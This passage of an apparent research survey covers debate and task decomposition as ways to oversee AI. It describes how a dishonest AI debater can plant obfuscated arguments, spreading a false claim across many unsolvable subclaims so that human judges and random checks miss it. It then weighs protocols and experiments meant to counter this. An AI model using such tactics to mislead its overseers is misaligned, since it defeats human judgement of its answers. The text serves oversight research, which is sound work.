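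20/1,024 ≈ 2%.

The honest debater would need 512 checks for a 50% chance of finding the false leaf, and a debate that follows one random path has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it. Each new level doubles the number of leaves the honest debater would have to search, but the dishonest debater has to make only one more uncertain statement along the path that the debate follows.

The example does not show where the debater would find so many relevant statements that nobody can settle, or how a judge would check a leaf that contains some of them. Barnes and Christiano describe a looser method for physics. The debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim should be substantial enough to support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. After repeating this many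 times, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to argue for almost anything.

A debater can also spread a lie over several leaves. Barnes and colleagues consider a counting problem in which the debaters can count exactly in short ranges but can only estimate the count in long ones. Suppose both debaters happen to know the exact total for one long range, and the dishonest one claims a total that is 8 too high. The dishonest debater adds about half the excess to the estimate for each half of the range, and does the same at every later split. After ten splits, if the estimates are good, roughly 8 of the 1,024 short ranges have a wrong count, and a random path reaches one of them less than 1% of the time. A larger lie would leave more errors and be easier to catch.

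### Why an honest argument can look the same

If a judge refuses to trust any long argument when the opponent says that it contains an error but can't find it, a dishonest debater can defeat any long honest argument by saying that. If the judge instead accepts every argument in which nobody can show an error, obfuscated arguments win. Whether a complicated argument is honest or obfuscated, the judge sees one debater say that it is very probably sound and the other say that it very probably isn't.

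Checking a few steps doesn't help much, because almost every step of the obfuscated argument is correct, just as every step of the honest one is.

Length and complexity don't distinguish the two kinds of argument either. Barnes and Christiano wrote out part of an honest argument about one of their physics questions. With less than half of the tree filled in, it had around 30 nodes, and an error in any one of many nodes could have undermined it. The debaters' probabilities at the leaves differed by about four percentage points at most. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure about a leaf to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable to ask.

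A judge who is suspicious of arguments that don't reflect how the debater reached the answer would suspect some honest experts too. Experts often rely on shortcuts learned from experience, and to convince a layperson they have to justify each shortcut or give a much longer argument without it.

The honest debater can still win by convincing the judge that the opponent would have found an error if there were one, as in the factoring example. The problem remains when the opponent would not have found it, when the honest debater doesn't know whether the opponent would have, or when they know the opponent would have but can't explain why.

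### What debaters with limited computing power can establish

The original proof that debate could settle any problem in PSPACE assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power, so they could factor N and point to the false range. Adding cross-examination extended the result to NEXP, a class that is at least as large and includes puzzles whose solutions are far too long for anyone to write down. This result also assumed unlimited computing power.

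Irving and colleagues did not expect real systems to have this power, and they called the complexity theory results "analogies only". They hoped that models would learn compact ways of thinking about problems whose full explanation in human terms would be enormous. The debaters could then explain only the disputed part.

If a model reaches an answer in 1,000 steps, and each step takes another 1,000 to explain to a person, the full explanation has a million steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from 2024, describes a protocol in which one debater writes out the original 1,000 steps, the opponent picks one, and the first debater explains only that step. This takes about 2,000 steps. But if the opponent knows that one of the original steps is wrong and can't tell which, the debaters may have to expand them all, which would take a million steps.

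Barnes and Christiano therefore conclude that the earlier hope was too optimistic. If the debaters can do only a feasible amount of computation, a debate can reliably establish only claims in a class called MA. Each claim in this class has a complete justification of manageable length, which a checker can go through in a manageable number of steps. The checker may make random choices and occasionally be wrong. In the definition used in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the steps can include questions to a human judge. If the claim is true, the checker must accept at least one justification with a probability above two thirds. If the claim is false, the probability of acceptance must be below one third for every justification. Repeating the check makes errors rarer.

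Debate still has a useful role. A commenter on *Debate update* suggested that both debaters write out their whole arguments beforehand, so that each can quote unsupported passages from the other's. Barnes agreed that this works and said it was close to how people would probably run debates in practice. The judge doesn't have to read everything, because the opponent can read it and point out the bad step. But the whole argument has to be short enough for the debaters to write down, and the earlier hope was to avoid this limit.

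The restriction rules out a lot of expert knowledge. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% sure of an answer far more often than they can justify that confidence to a layperson in a reasonably short written argument. A model may rely on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. As Barnes explained to Filan, the model could in principle defend the rule by stating how well it did on each half of the training data, then on each half of whichever half the opponent disputes, and so on. But an efficient model won't have stored the rule's results on every example, so it can't identify where a false statement about them goes wrong.

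### Would such arguments look suspicious?

A commenter on *Debate update* pointed out that the structure of the dishonest argument about factoring is suspicious, and wondered whether the physics examples were a special case. Barnes replied that the argument only has to look normal to the judge. An expert may find it odd, but that suspicion doesn't help unless the expert can explain it. In the interview with Filan, Barnes said that in a debate about mechanics, an argument based on forces might seem a bit fishy, because arguments based on energy are generally simpler. In a debate about quantum physics, Barnes would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. The judges in these experiments had passed a test designed to exclude people who were good at physics, so they were unlikely to have such suspicions even about mechanics.

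The same commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is of this kind. Barnes called this the obvious next step but doubted that it would be enough, because the honest debater may suspect the argument only from having worked through many physics problems and learned that one approach feels clean and another messy. Debate is bad at testing knowledge that comes from noticing patterns. This reply is convincing when the suspicion is based on feel, but weaker when the honest debater can say what is wrong with the argument's structure, as with factoring. Nobody has measured which case is more common.

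A comment on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* raises the different objection that an obfuscated argument has to spread the chance of error over many leaves, which may often be recognisably hard outside number theory. For example, a model that has learned a language only from untranslated text might struggle to invent a false translation that doesn't soon contradict itself.

The reply was that weak forms of obfuscation are probably common, because a debater who is asked for the best of something can usually give an answer that more work would improve. In most such cases the opponent could win with a larger computing budget, so the overseer could test an answer by checking whether the verdict depends on which debater has the larger budget. Factoring is different because a somewhat larger budget doesn't help close the extremely wide gap between making no progress and finding a factor.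 Someone would have to show that gaps like this occur only in problems with some extra structure that debate rules could exploit.

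## Debate protocols designed to work when subclaims cannot be solved

An obfuscated argument works only if it contains subclaims that the honest debater can't check. The simplest defence is to ban such subclaims and make the debater write everything out, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023 as doubly-efficient debate.

### Writing out the whole argument

In doubly-efficient debate, Alice carries out the task and writes down every step. Where a step calls for human judgement, she predicts what a person would say. Bob reads the transcript and names one step he considers wrong. A person judges only that step, and the verdict settles the debate. No step can be too hard for a person to judge, because the protocol requires steps that a person could judge directly. If Bob suspects a mistake, he can go through the transcript until he finds it.

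"Doubly-efficient" refers to the work of both the debaters and the judge. If the task takes T steps, the honest debater's work grows roughly as T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T.

Human judgement is often uncertain, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version with probabilities. In their example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out a study because it has a clear flaw. She must state how likely a person is to agree that the flaw exists, say 75%. If Bob objects, a group of people judges the question, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

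Small errors in thousands of such probabilities could still add up to a wrong conclusion. The guarantee therefore requires that, for some number K, the probability of the conclusion is off by less than Kε whenever no judgement's probability is off by more than ε. The number of human judgements grows as K² and can be large even when it doesn't grow with the task. With K = 1, the published rules call for about 20 million samples of human judgement on the disputed step, though a practical version could presumably use far fewer.

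The drawback of this protocol is that it requires a long transcript. For the pull request, Alice would have to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. That may be feasible for 1,000 lines, but not for a conclusion that rests on patterns from a model's entire training data. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to handle such conclusions, which splitting the task was supposed to address.

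### Questions with a planted answer

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes a protocol that still splits the problem into subproblems, but lets Bob test whether Alice can solve the kind her argument relies on. In the factoring debate, Bob can't name the range that contains a factor, but he can multiply two primes of his choice and ask a fresh copy of Alice the same sort of question about the product. Bob knows the answer because he chose the primes. If the copy fails, Bob can make that question the topic of the debate and win. If it succeeds, he has to dispute a step of the original argument as usual.

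Bob could take code similar to that in the pull request, insert a fault that makes simultaneous saves collide, and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the saves are safe. This would directly test for hidden difficulty, because it would show whether the solver can do subtasks of this kind, and nobody would have to solve the real one.

The test works only if Bob can produce a problem together with its answer, even though he couldn't solve such a problem from scratch. Alice must also be unable to tell planted problems from real ones, or she could behave differently on them. This second requirement looks doubtful for code, since a deliberately inserted fault may be easier to spot than an accidental one.

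Some problems don't allow planting. With a cryptographic hash function, for example, nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output. Suppose the problem is to take a given text and find a second text so that the hash of the two together equals a fixed value. Anyone can check a solution, but to plant one, Bob would have to find two texts that hash to the fixed value, which is as hard as solving the problem. If the value can vary from problem to problem, planting is easy, because Bob can pick both texts and set the value to their hash.

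A commenter asked why a dishonest Alice couldn't answer "I don't know" to planted questions. The respondent said this would count against her only if the planted questions were about as hard as the real ones, and that nobody knew how to state this assumption usefully. The respondent also said that a different protocol with better properties was coming, which was presumably prover-estimator debate.

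### Making the prover find the mistake

In ordinary debate, Bob loses if he can't find the flaw in Alice's argument. Prover-estimator debate instead makes Alice find the flaw in Bob's estimates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published it in 2025 and corrected it in July 2026. Alice is the prover, who answers the question and splits it into subclaims. Bob is the estimator, and his only job is to say how likely each claim is to be true. The debate runs as follows:

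1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes. A random draw with that probability gives a provisional answer, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches hers.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the question into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely each one is given the answers to the earlier ones.
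4. Random draws with those probabilities settle every subclaim provisionally, and an agreed rule combines the results into an outcome for the question, 1 for yes or 0 for no.
5. Alice receives a reward for that round, chooses a subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2 with Bob's probability for that subclaim.
6. After the last split, a person judges the remaining subclaim, and that judgement replaces the random outcome.

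The reward in each round is

stake × direction × (outcome − Bob's probability),

where the direction is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes rise from round to round, so a mistake that Alice exposes late in the debate outweighs what she lost earlier.

The factoring argument is an example of why obfuscation stops working. Bob knows from the fast test that N is not prime, so he gives Alice's main claim a probability of 0. He can't tell which of her 1,000 claims about ranges is false, so he gives each a 99.9% chance of being true.

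His estimates also have to be consistent with each other. If he treated the claims as independent, there would be about a 37% chance that all 1,000 were true, which would contradict the probability of 0 he gave the main claim. Instead, he says that exactly one claim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Once a draw makes one claim false, he gives every later claim a probability of 100%.

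Alice now has to choose a range and say which way the 99.9% is wrong. Suppose someone can then check that range. If she says "too low", she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the remaining case. Her average gain is

0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.

Saying "too high" also gives an average of 0. To do better, she would have to know something about where the factor lies. If she splits the chosen range into 1,000 smaller ones, Bob spreads his remaining doubt across them, so each new subclaim has a one in a million chance of being false.

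Some obfuscated arguments spread their doubt less evenly. For the general case, the proof takes Alice's strategy as given and starts with Bob assigning equal probability to every combination of answers. If Alice can tell his estimates from the truth on average, an adjustment removes that difference. After a limited number of adjustments, each adding only a little to Bob's computation, she can no longer tell his estimates from the truth. Nobody can carry out this procedure, because every adjustment requires the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists and is not too large, but training has to find him.

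### Provability and stability

An honest Alice can rely on a reward only if her argument is provable and stable. Provable means that Alice can solve any part of her argument that Bob's estimates might lead her to. The formal definition depends on 𝒜, the set of strategies available to the prover. A way of splitting questions is 𝒜-provable with probability 1 − γ if a single strategy in 𝒜 correctly answers the original question, all the subclaims and all the leaves on at least a fraction 1 − γ of the questions.

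Stability limits how much small errors in the subclaim probabilities can change the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if Bob's implied probability for the main claim is within ρε of the true value whenever his probability for every subclaim is within ε of its true value. With ρ = 4, errors of up to 10 percentage points in the subclaim probabilities can shift the main claim's probability by at most 40 points.

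Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that this is the same as a known quantity called fractional block sensitivity. To calculate it, give each subclaim a weight tᵢ ≥ 0, so that any set of subclaims whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible ρ is then

ρ = min (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q).

An example adapted from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows how much ρ depends on the structure of an argument. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it. If 66 do, at least 17 of those would have to be wrong to change the conclusion, so ρ = 66/17 ≈ 3.9. If only 50 do, one wrong paper would change the conclusion, so ρ = 50. If the claim requires all 99 papers to be right, and they are, ρ = 99.

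### What the bounds guarantee

Let d be the number of levels of splitting. If Alice's way of splitting questions is provable and stable, each with probability 1 − γ, then on all but a share 2γ of the questions she can earn an average of at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

by being honest, whatever Bob does. This is the completeness bound. The soundness bound says that for every strategy Alice might use, some Bob keeps her average reward over all questions below

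P(Alice's answer is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is an error term that shrinks if Bob does more computation. The size of his computation, counting each use of Alice's strategy as one step, is at most proportional to

q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²,

where n is the length of the question. The soundness bound requires neither provability nor stability.

With ρ = 4 and d = 5, the stake is 1/4⁶ = 1/4,096 for the opening draw and 1/1,024 for the first consistency check. It then quadruples each round until it reaches 1 for the person's judgement. If Alice is right and Bob says that she is certainly wrong, she loses the opening reward of 1/4,096. But to stay consistent, Bob has to be off by at least 1/4 on one of the subclaims, at least 1/16 on one at the next level, and so on down to 1/1,024 at the leaf, where the stake is 1. If he starts telling the truth before then, he loses just as much for being inconsistent.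 He therefore loses at least 1/1,024 to deny Alice 1/4,096, and an honest Alice can count on at least 1/4,096 on average.

A prover who is always wrong earns less than η on average. The bounds separate this prover from an honest one only if η is below 1/4,096, which makes 1/η² more than about 17 million. η has to be smaller still to distinguish a prover who is only occasionally wrong. With the proof's settings, keeping the share of wrong answers below 5% requires η = 0.01/4,096, which makes 1/η² about 168 billion. Each extra level of splitting divides the honest reward by 4, so 1/η² has to grow by a factor of 16.

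The number of subclaims matters even more. The factor 2^(3q) is about a billion when q is 10 and has 90 digits when q is 99, so Alice would need to divide her 99 papers into small groups. These figures are upper limits on what Bob needs, and a trained model may need far less. But an average reward of 1/4,096 is a weak training signal when a single debate can end with a gain or loss close to 1.

The July 2026 correction changed the definition of stability. The 2025 version required errors to shrink at each step from subclaims to the main claim, so that the main claim's probability was always closer to the truth than the least accurate subclaim probability. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives the example of an argument where 90% confidence in each subclaim should give, say, 95% confidence in the main claim. The corrected version lets errors grow by a factor of up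 to ρ at each level, and the bounds above depend on that factor.

The reason seems to be that Bob's errors on different subclaims can occur together. The 2025 definition limited his error on each subclaim for every possible pattern of earlier answers, while the corrected proof limits only his overall error on each one. Suppose all the subclaims are true, but Bob says there is a 1% chance that every one of them is false. His overall probability for each subclaim is then off by only 1%, but so is his probability for the main claim, even if the main claim needs only a majority of the subclaims to be true. Errors measured this way can't be guaranteed to shrink, however much evidence Alice has.

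### True claims that the protocol turns away

Bob's method of spreading doubt also works against some honest arguments. Suppose the rules assume ρ = 4, and Alice defends a true claim by splitting it once into 1,000 steps, all of which have to be right. Bob falsely says that the claim is certainly wrong and that one step is false, but that it is equally likely to be any of them, so he gives each step a 99.9% chance of being right. Alice knows that every step is right, so she picks one and says that his 99.9% is too low. She gains 0.001. If Bob had been honest, she would have gained 1/4² = 0.0625, so Bob does better by lying.

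Setting ρ to 1,000 would restore the guarantee but cut the reward for honesty to one in a million for a single split. Splitting into smaller groups doesn't help either. An argument that splits in two at each of ten levels, and needs both halves every time, has ρ = 2. But 2¹⁰ = 1,024, the number of leaves, so the protocol searches no more efficiently than picking leaves at random.

The verdict on a pull request can be fragile in this way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice could provide thorough tests that are convincing together even if Bob doubts each one. This should work well for bugs that many tests would reveal. It would help less with simultaneous saves, which may collide only when two requests arrive within a few milliseconds of each other.

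True claims with unsolvable parts have the same problem. If neither debater can settle the check on simultaneous saves, Bob can assign 50% to both that check and the whole verdict. Alice can't say whether his probabilities are too high or too low, so she earns the same whether the pull request is safe or not. Hidden difficulty therefore no longer helps a dishonest prover, but the overseer still doesn't learn whether to merge.

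This is a good trade if accepting a false claim is much worse than turning away a true one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe stability as a requirement for usefulness and not for safety. But that holds only under several conditions:

- **Similar abilities.** Bob has to know roughly what Alice knows. When a commenter asked what happens if only Alice knows where the flaw is, Irving replied that the argument would fail if she were a very different or stronger model.
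- **Sound human judgement.** If people systematically misjudge some kinds of claim, even a full check of the whole tree could reach the wrong answer, and the debate would only reach it faster.
- **Independent evidence.** One way to make an argument stable is to replace each judgement with a majority vote over several independent pieces of evidence. If the evidence shares a hidden flaw, the vote can be wrong, and nothing in the protocol checks for this. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a judge with three pieces of evidence could even tell if they were independent.

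The soundness bound is also an average over many questions. It means that debaters don't gain by lying often, but it doesn't guarantee that the judge will catch any particular lie.

### Does this solve the problem of obfuscated arguments?

Barnes, whose experiments first exposed the problem, commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that she was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for oversight by decomposition. She also found the paper's title, which begins "Avoiding Obfuscation", a bit misleading. Irving replied that he agreed.

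Jacob Pfau of the UK AI Security Institute asked Barnes why the result wasn't a substantial update. He wondered if she had already known that obfuscation threatens only completeness, or if she thought Bob's computation was too large to matter in practice. Barnes answered that she had always seen it as a completeness problem. An overseer can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The original challenge was to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same, and in her view the new protocol doesn't solve the examples in her 2020 post with Christiano.

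Barnes seems right about this, since the honest physics arguments in that post were fragile too. Still, prover-estimator debate removes the reward for obfuscation without anyone having to recognise it, whereas ignoring all suspicious arguments requires someone to decide which ones are suspicious. The result also gives a precise condition under which honest arguments succeed.

How much this helps depends on how many true claims have stable arguments. Barnes has some hope that most do, and suspects that her honest debaters might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence. She also hopes for a protocol that recognises when an argument follows the debaters' own understanding, in which case they could quickly find any faulty branch. The judge could then trust some long, fragile arguments.

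Provability requires that Alice be able to answer the subclaims. Without this requirement, she could make any argument look stable. Irving pointed out that a mathematical re-encoding can give any problem plenty of independent evidence, but only by creating questions that the debaters may be unable to answer.

### A simpler protocol and a limit on all of them

In October 2026, Li and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, designed a protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits the claim and states an answer for each subclaim. Bob calculates ρ from her answers and the rule that combines them. If ρ exceeds an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight tᵢ, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a person judges a leaf.

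Bob doesn't need to know which subclaim is false, because he picks one at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's answer to the main claim is wrong, the subclaims she got wrong have a total weight of at least 1 out of ρ, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. In the example with 66 of 99 papers, he would pick one of the 66 at random. Over d levels, he catches Alice with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

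With ρ = 4 and d = 5, the chance of catching a wrong answer is at least 1 in 1,024 per debate, so about 3,070 debates are enough to catch one 95% of the time. By comparison, a tree that splits into 99 subclaims at each of five levels has 9.5 billion leaves. The guarantee holds for every question, not just on average, and Bob can follow the same procedure against any Alice. In prover-estimator debate, he has to adapt to her strategy, which is probably harder to train.

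An honest Alice must still solve every subclaim and keep ρ low, so the protocol also rejects fragile arguments. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol of this kind can avoid this drawback. If ρ is at least 4 at every split of a five-level tree, Bob and the judge must examine at least 922 leaves between them to be right 95% of the time, even if they can see the whole tree. If the conclusion depends on every leaf being right, the same formula shows that they must examine at least 90% of the leaves.

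The proof assumes that each leaf asks a different question and that debaters can learn about human judgement only by asking for or predicting individual answers. A better protocol would have to use further structure in those answers. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by Chen, Kalai and Xi, partly does this, and without an opponent. According to Li and colleagues, a single prover can convince the checker if the conclusion would survive errors in a small fraction of the judgements, or if the judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern. The robustness condition is a special case of low ρ, while the algebraic pattern is the kind of extra structure that the lower bound leaves out. It is hard to see why human judgements about code or research would follow such a pattern.

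### An attempt to train it

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models as both the prover and the estimator. Both started as copies of a small Llama model with about a billion parameters. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 stood in for the human judge. Training ran for up to 100 rounds. In each round, they trained the estimator to match the judge's verdicts on the subclaims, and after every fifth round they trained the prover on its rewards.

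Neither model improved much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, though the larger one took four days for 120 rounds. In one debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims drifted from the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator put every probability near 50%.

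Guan and Hou's results show that the correct incentives are not enough to make small models learn the debate game. The two also conclude that there is a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn through training, and that scale alone doesn't explain the failure, but their experiment doesn't establish this. The prover was too weak to split a reading question sensibly, so the theory's conditions never held, and Guan and Hou list model size and limited computing power among the limitations. The training also differed from the protocol, because the estimator saw verdicts on subclaims throughout the debate, which an overseer wouldn't have for subclaims that nobody can judge.

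Guan and Hou's results are not evidence about obfuscation, since they built no arguments with hidden flaws and kept the trees shallow. In the discussion with Barnes, Irving thought that most oversight experiments since the original debate paper had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes would prefer to run fewer, deeper debates with well-trained human judges, and to test whether the debates reach the right answer very reliably instead of whether they beat a baseline.

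Pfau suggested a test in which the judge has to decide whether a textbook's proof of a theorem uses a particular second theorem. The debaters can see the proof, but the judge can't. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so checking the steps doesn't show which proof is in the textbook. The honest debater has to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally use, and Pfau was unsure what independent evidence could support that argument.

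## Experiments in solving problems piece by piece

All of these protocols depend on someone being able to split a problem into useful parts. In 2018, Ought began testing whether people can do this. When someone fails to solve a part, it may have been hard for anyone, or hard only because the solver wasn't given necessary information about the whole problem. An overseer may be unable to foresee either difficulty, but extra context fixes only the second. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether a person with all the information could have solved the part.

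### Ten minutes each

From September to November 2018, Ben Goldhaber ran an experiment for Ought called Relay. A programmer spent ten minutes on a puzzle from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both some mathematics and a working program. The next programmer, who hadn't seen any of the earlier work, took over the notes and code. One of the simpler puzzles asks in how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. The website checks answers automatically, so nobody had to judge whether a chain of programmers had succeeded.

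Ought (2018) counted 98 sign-ups and 281 attempts on 40 problems, which took about 47 hours of work. The players solved four of the problems. A later count gives 103 volunteers and 48 hours, with the same four solutions.

Four out of 40 is a better result than it sounds, because many chains ended before a player working alone and uninterrupted would have finished. That player would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The average problem received about 70 minutes from everyone combined, but 15 of the 40 had fewer than five attempts and so received at most 40 minutes.

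That excuse doesn't apply to the longest chain, in which 41 players spent nearly seven hours on a problem about the digits of large numbers. They made substantial progress, but one line of the code treated the first digit wrongly, and the mistake was still there when the last player stopped. To find it, a player had to understand in ten minutes both the problem and a program written by strangers. Another chain came within about a hundred-millionth of the right answer.

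One participant recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried and gave no clear next step. Reading the problem and the notes sometimes took the whole ten minutes. The participant made the most progress when a predecessor had isolated a step that needed no knowledge of the rest. On one problem about primes, for example, a predecessor had noted that the program needed a fast primality test, and ten minutes was enough to write one.

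Most programmers can also guess how much work a primality test takes, because many of them have written one. The previous player had therefore both removed the need for context and chosen a step that was unlikely to hold surprises. The experiment can't show which helped more. The players' own tactics mostly dealt with context. They restated the problem in simpler terms, struck out dead ends, and spent part of a turn preparing the next player's turn. They also wrote tests for subproblems and marked which tasks on a list were ready to do and which were still too vague.

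Ought notes that some players couldn't have solved these problems alone, which makes it hard to blame the failures on splitting up the work. The organisers later concluded only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient than one person working alone, and said "probably" because they had made no rigorous comparison. By one second-hand account, the notes were mostly useless, and eventually somebody ignored them and solved the whole problem in a single turn. If that happened often, some of the four solutions weren't examples of divided work.

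### Trees that took too long

In Relay, each person passed the whole problem to the next. In a second series of experiments, Ought used a web application called Mosaic to build task trees, in which each person saw one question and could delegate parts of it. Seven to ten people from OpenAI and similar organisations met for seven one-hour sessions, mostly to answer reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. In most sessions, each person had 90 seconds per question or subquestion.

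A person working alone answers such a question in 5 to 10 minutes, but the groups needed at least one or two hours, so they solved only a few. Nearly all of the extra time must have come from splitting the questions up, because they were easy for anyone who could read the passage. Ought expected that the participants could learn to solve them reliably with more practice and time, and judged that factored cognition was neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard.

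To save time, Ought added "oracles", people with full background information and no time limit, who directly answered the subquestions that seemed least informative about whether splitting works. This was sensible, but someone had to recognise in advance which subquestions would be easy to split. If a subquestion only looked easy to split, an oracle could answer it directly, and nobody would learn that the tree of subquestions had depended on a hard one.

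In March 2019, Ought switched from splitting tasks to splitting the evaluation of answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a judge who could read only 650 characters and had to decide which of two experts was telling the truth about a music review. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each question went to another judge, who again had to choose between an honest answer and a malicious one. One tree of questions grew to 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, and the top-level question was still unanswered after more than two months. Ought calls this an extreme case, but the original question doesn't look as if it would take that long.

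Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as people tried to win the game. Some interesting tactics emerged, but many were too specific to the rules and to music reviews. Participants and staff both struggled to invent better ones, and Ought concluded that a few people needed to work on strategies full-time, preferably with some background in probability and logic. To get trees to finish, it also introduced a version in which the two experts agreed to explore a single path, much as in debate.

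### Judging film reviews one step at a time

Ought then ran a more modest experiment, with arguments written in advance (Ought, 2020). An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true, or at least 90% sure was false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument.

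Each judge saw only one step of this argument and did not see the review. Some saw the main claim, the subclaims and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the claim was if every subclaim was true. Others saw one subclaim with the quotations for and against it. At least four people judged each step, and the method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With arguments two levels deep, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, so it was right 69% of the time. People who each saw a fragment could therefore sometimes detect a bad argument about a text none of them had read.

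This success depended heavily on how Ought combined the judgements. Ought chose the rule behind these figures after seeing the data, and it follows the most sceptical judge of each step almost exactly. A rule that takes the median judge and requires 75% confidence is right 55% of the time, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. The judges disagreed widely about the same step, even though the arguments had only one to five steps. Arguments with one level did about as well as those with two, so the experiment doesn't show that further splitting helped.

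Disagreement of this kind would do much more damage in a larger tree. The two-level arguments averaged 4.2 steps, and 10 of the 24 true ones were accepted. If each step of a true argument had the same independent chance of passing, that chance would be about 81%, and a true argument with 20 such steps would pass less than 2% of the time.

Ought also examined the nine false claims that passed under a less sceptical rule. One was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations described the activists as "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which could describe teenagers or immature adults. Other parts of the review made clear that they were older, since one had graduated from college, but this was hard to show in a 200-character rebuttal. The judges didn't have the full review, and anyone who did would have rejected the claim.

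Another claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims said that the film made political statements, that its reception was politically charged, and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. None of them said that the reviewer was glad because of the politics, and in fact the reviewer was glad because of the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges had enough information to notice this gap but overlooked it. Ought lists overly complex steps as a cause in eight of the nine errors. This is the closest the experiment comes to hidden difficulty, because judging whether a conclusion follows from four short sentences looks easy.

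Some true claims received high probabilities from nearly all the judges, but no false claim did. An overseer might therefore use agreement among judges as weak evidence that a step is sound, though this would require paying several people to judge the step.

In six of the twelve cases where the method rejected a true claim, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. For example, one reviewer conveyed approval of a film through a paragraph about the heroine's bad day, but no single sentence in it revealed much about the film's quality. Mistakes by the people who built the arguments also contributed to eight of the twelve rejections.

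Since the experts were at least 90% sure of each claim after reading the review, none was supposed to be hard for someone with the full text. The experiment therefore tests how much difficulty splitting adds to easy work, and provides almost no evidence about parts that would be hard for anyone. Ought's own staff also wrote the claims and chose ones that suited small trees. Ought hoped to move on to trees five levels deep and to whole collections of books, but it stopped these experiments at the end of 2019 and went on to build Elicit, which began as a tool for forecasters.

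### Arithmetic with known steps

An early test with a language model removed both problems. The research group EleutherAI gave GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, nested arithmetic such as

((9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1).

In one version, ten worked examples showed GPT-3 how to evaluate the expression from the inside out, one step at a time. In the other, the examples showed only questions and answers. Accuracy was as follows:

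| Depth of nesting | Answer only | Step by step | Share of steps with a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4% | 66.4% | 33.8% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 39.5% | 59.3% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 17.2% | 79.6% |

Working in steps greatly improved accuracy at every depth, but accuracy still fell from 66% to 39% to 17% as depth increased. The right steps were known in advance and GPT-3 could see the whole expression throughout, so its failures came from mistakes in carrying out the steps, not from hidden difficulty or lost context.

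The steps did become harder, though, since the last column would otherwise have stayed roughly level. EleutherAI suggests that individual steps became too complex for the model. This is probably because each step also involved copying out the rest of the expression, which was longer and had more brackets at greater depths. The share of badly formed responses, often with unbalanced brackets, rose from 4.5% to 46%. An overseer could have predicted this kind of difficulty from the length of the expression.

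EleutherAI also tried multiple-choice word problems, where the model had to work out which calculations to do. GPT-3 scored between 21% and 22.5%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing, whether or not it saw worked solutions. The solutions left out some of the hardest reasoning, such as how to get from the story to the right formula, so imitating the written steps didn't help the model with that reasoning.

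Models now execute known steps far more reliably. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words, a number for each word, and instructions to keep a running total. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps. If a model gets each step right with independent probability p and never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of no mistakes is

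H = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

This gives 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999, so a small improvement in accuracy on each step allows much longer tasks.

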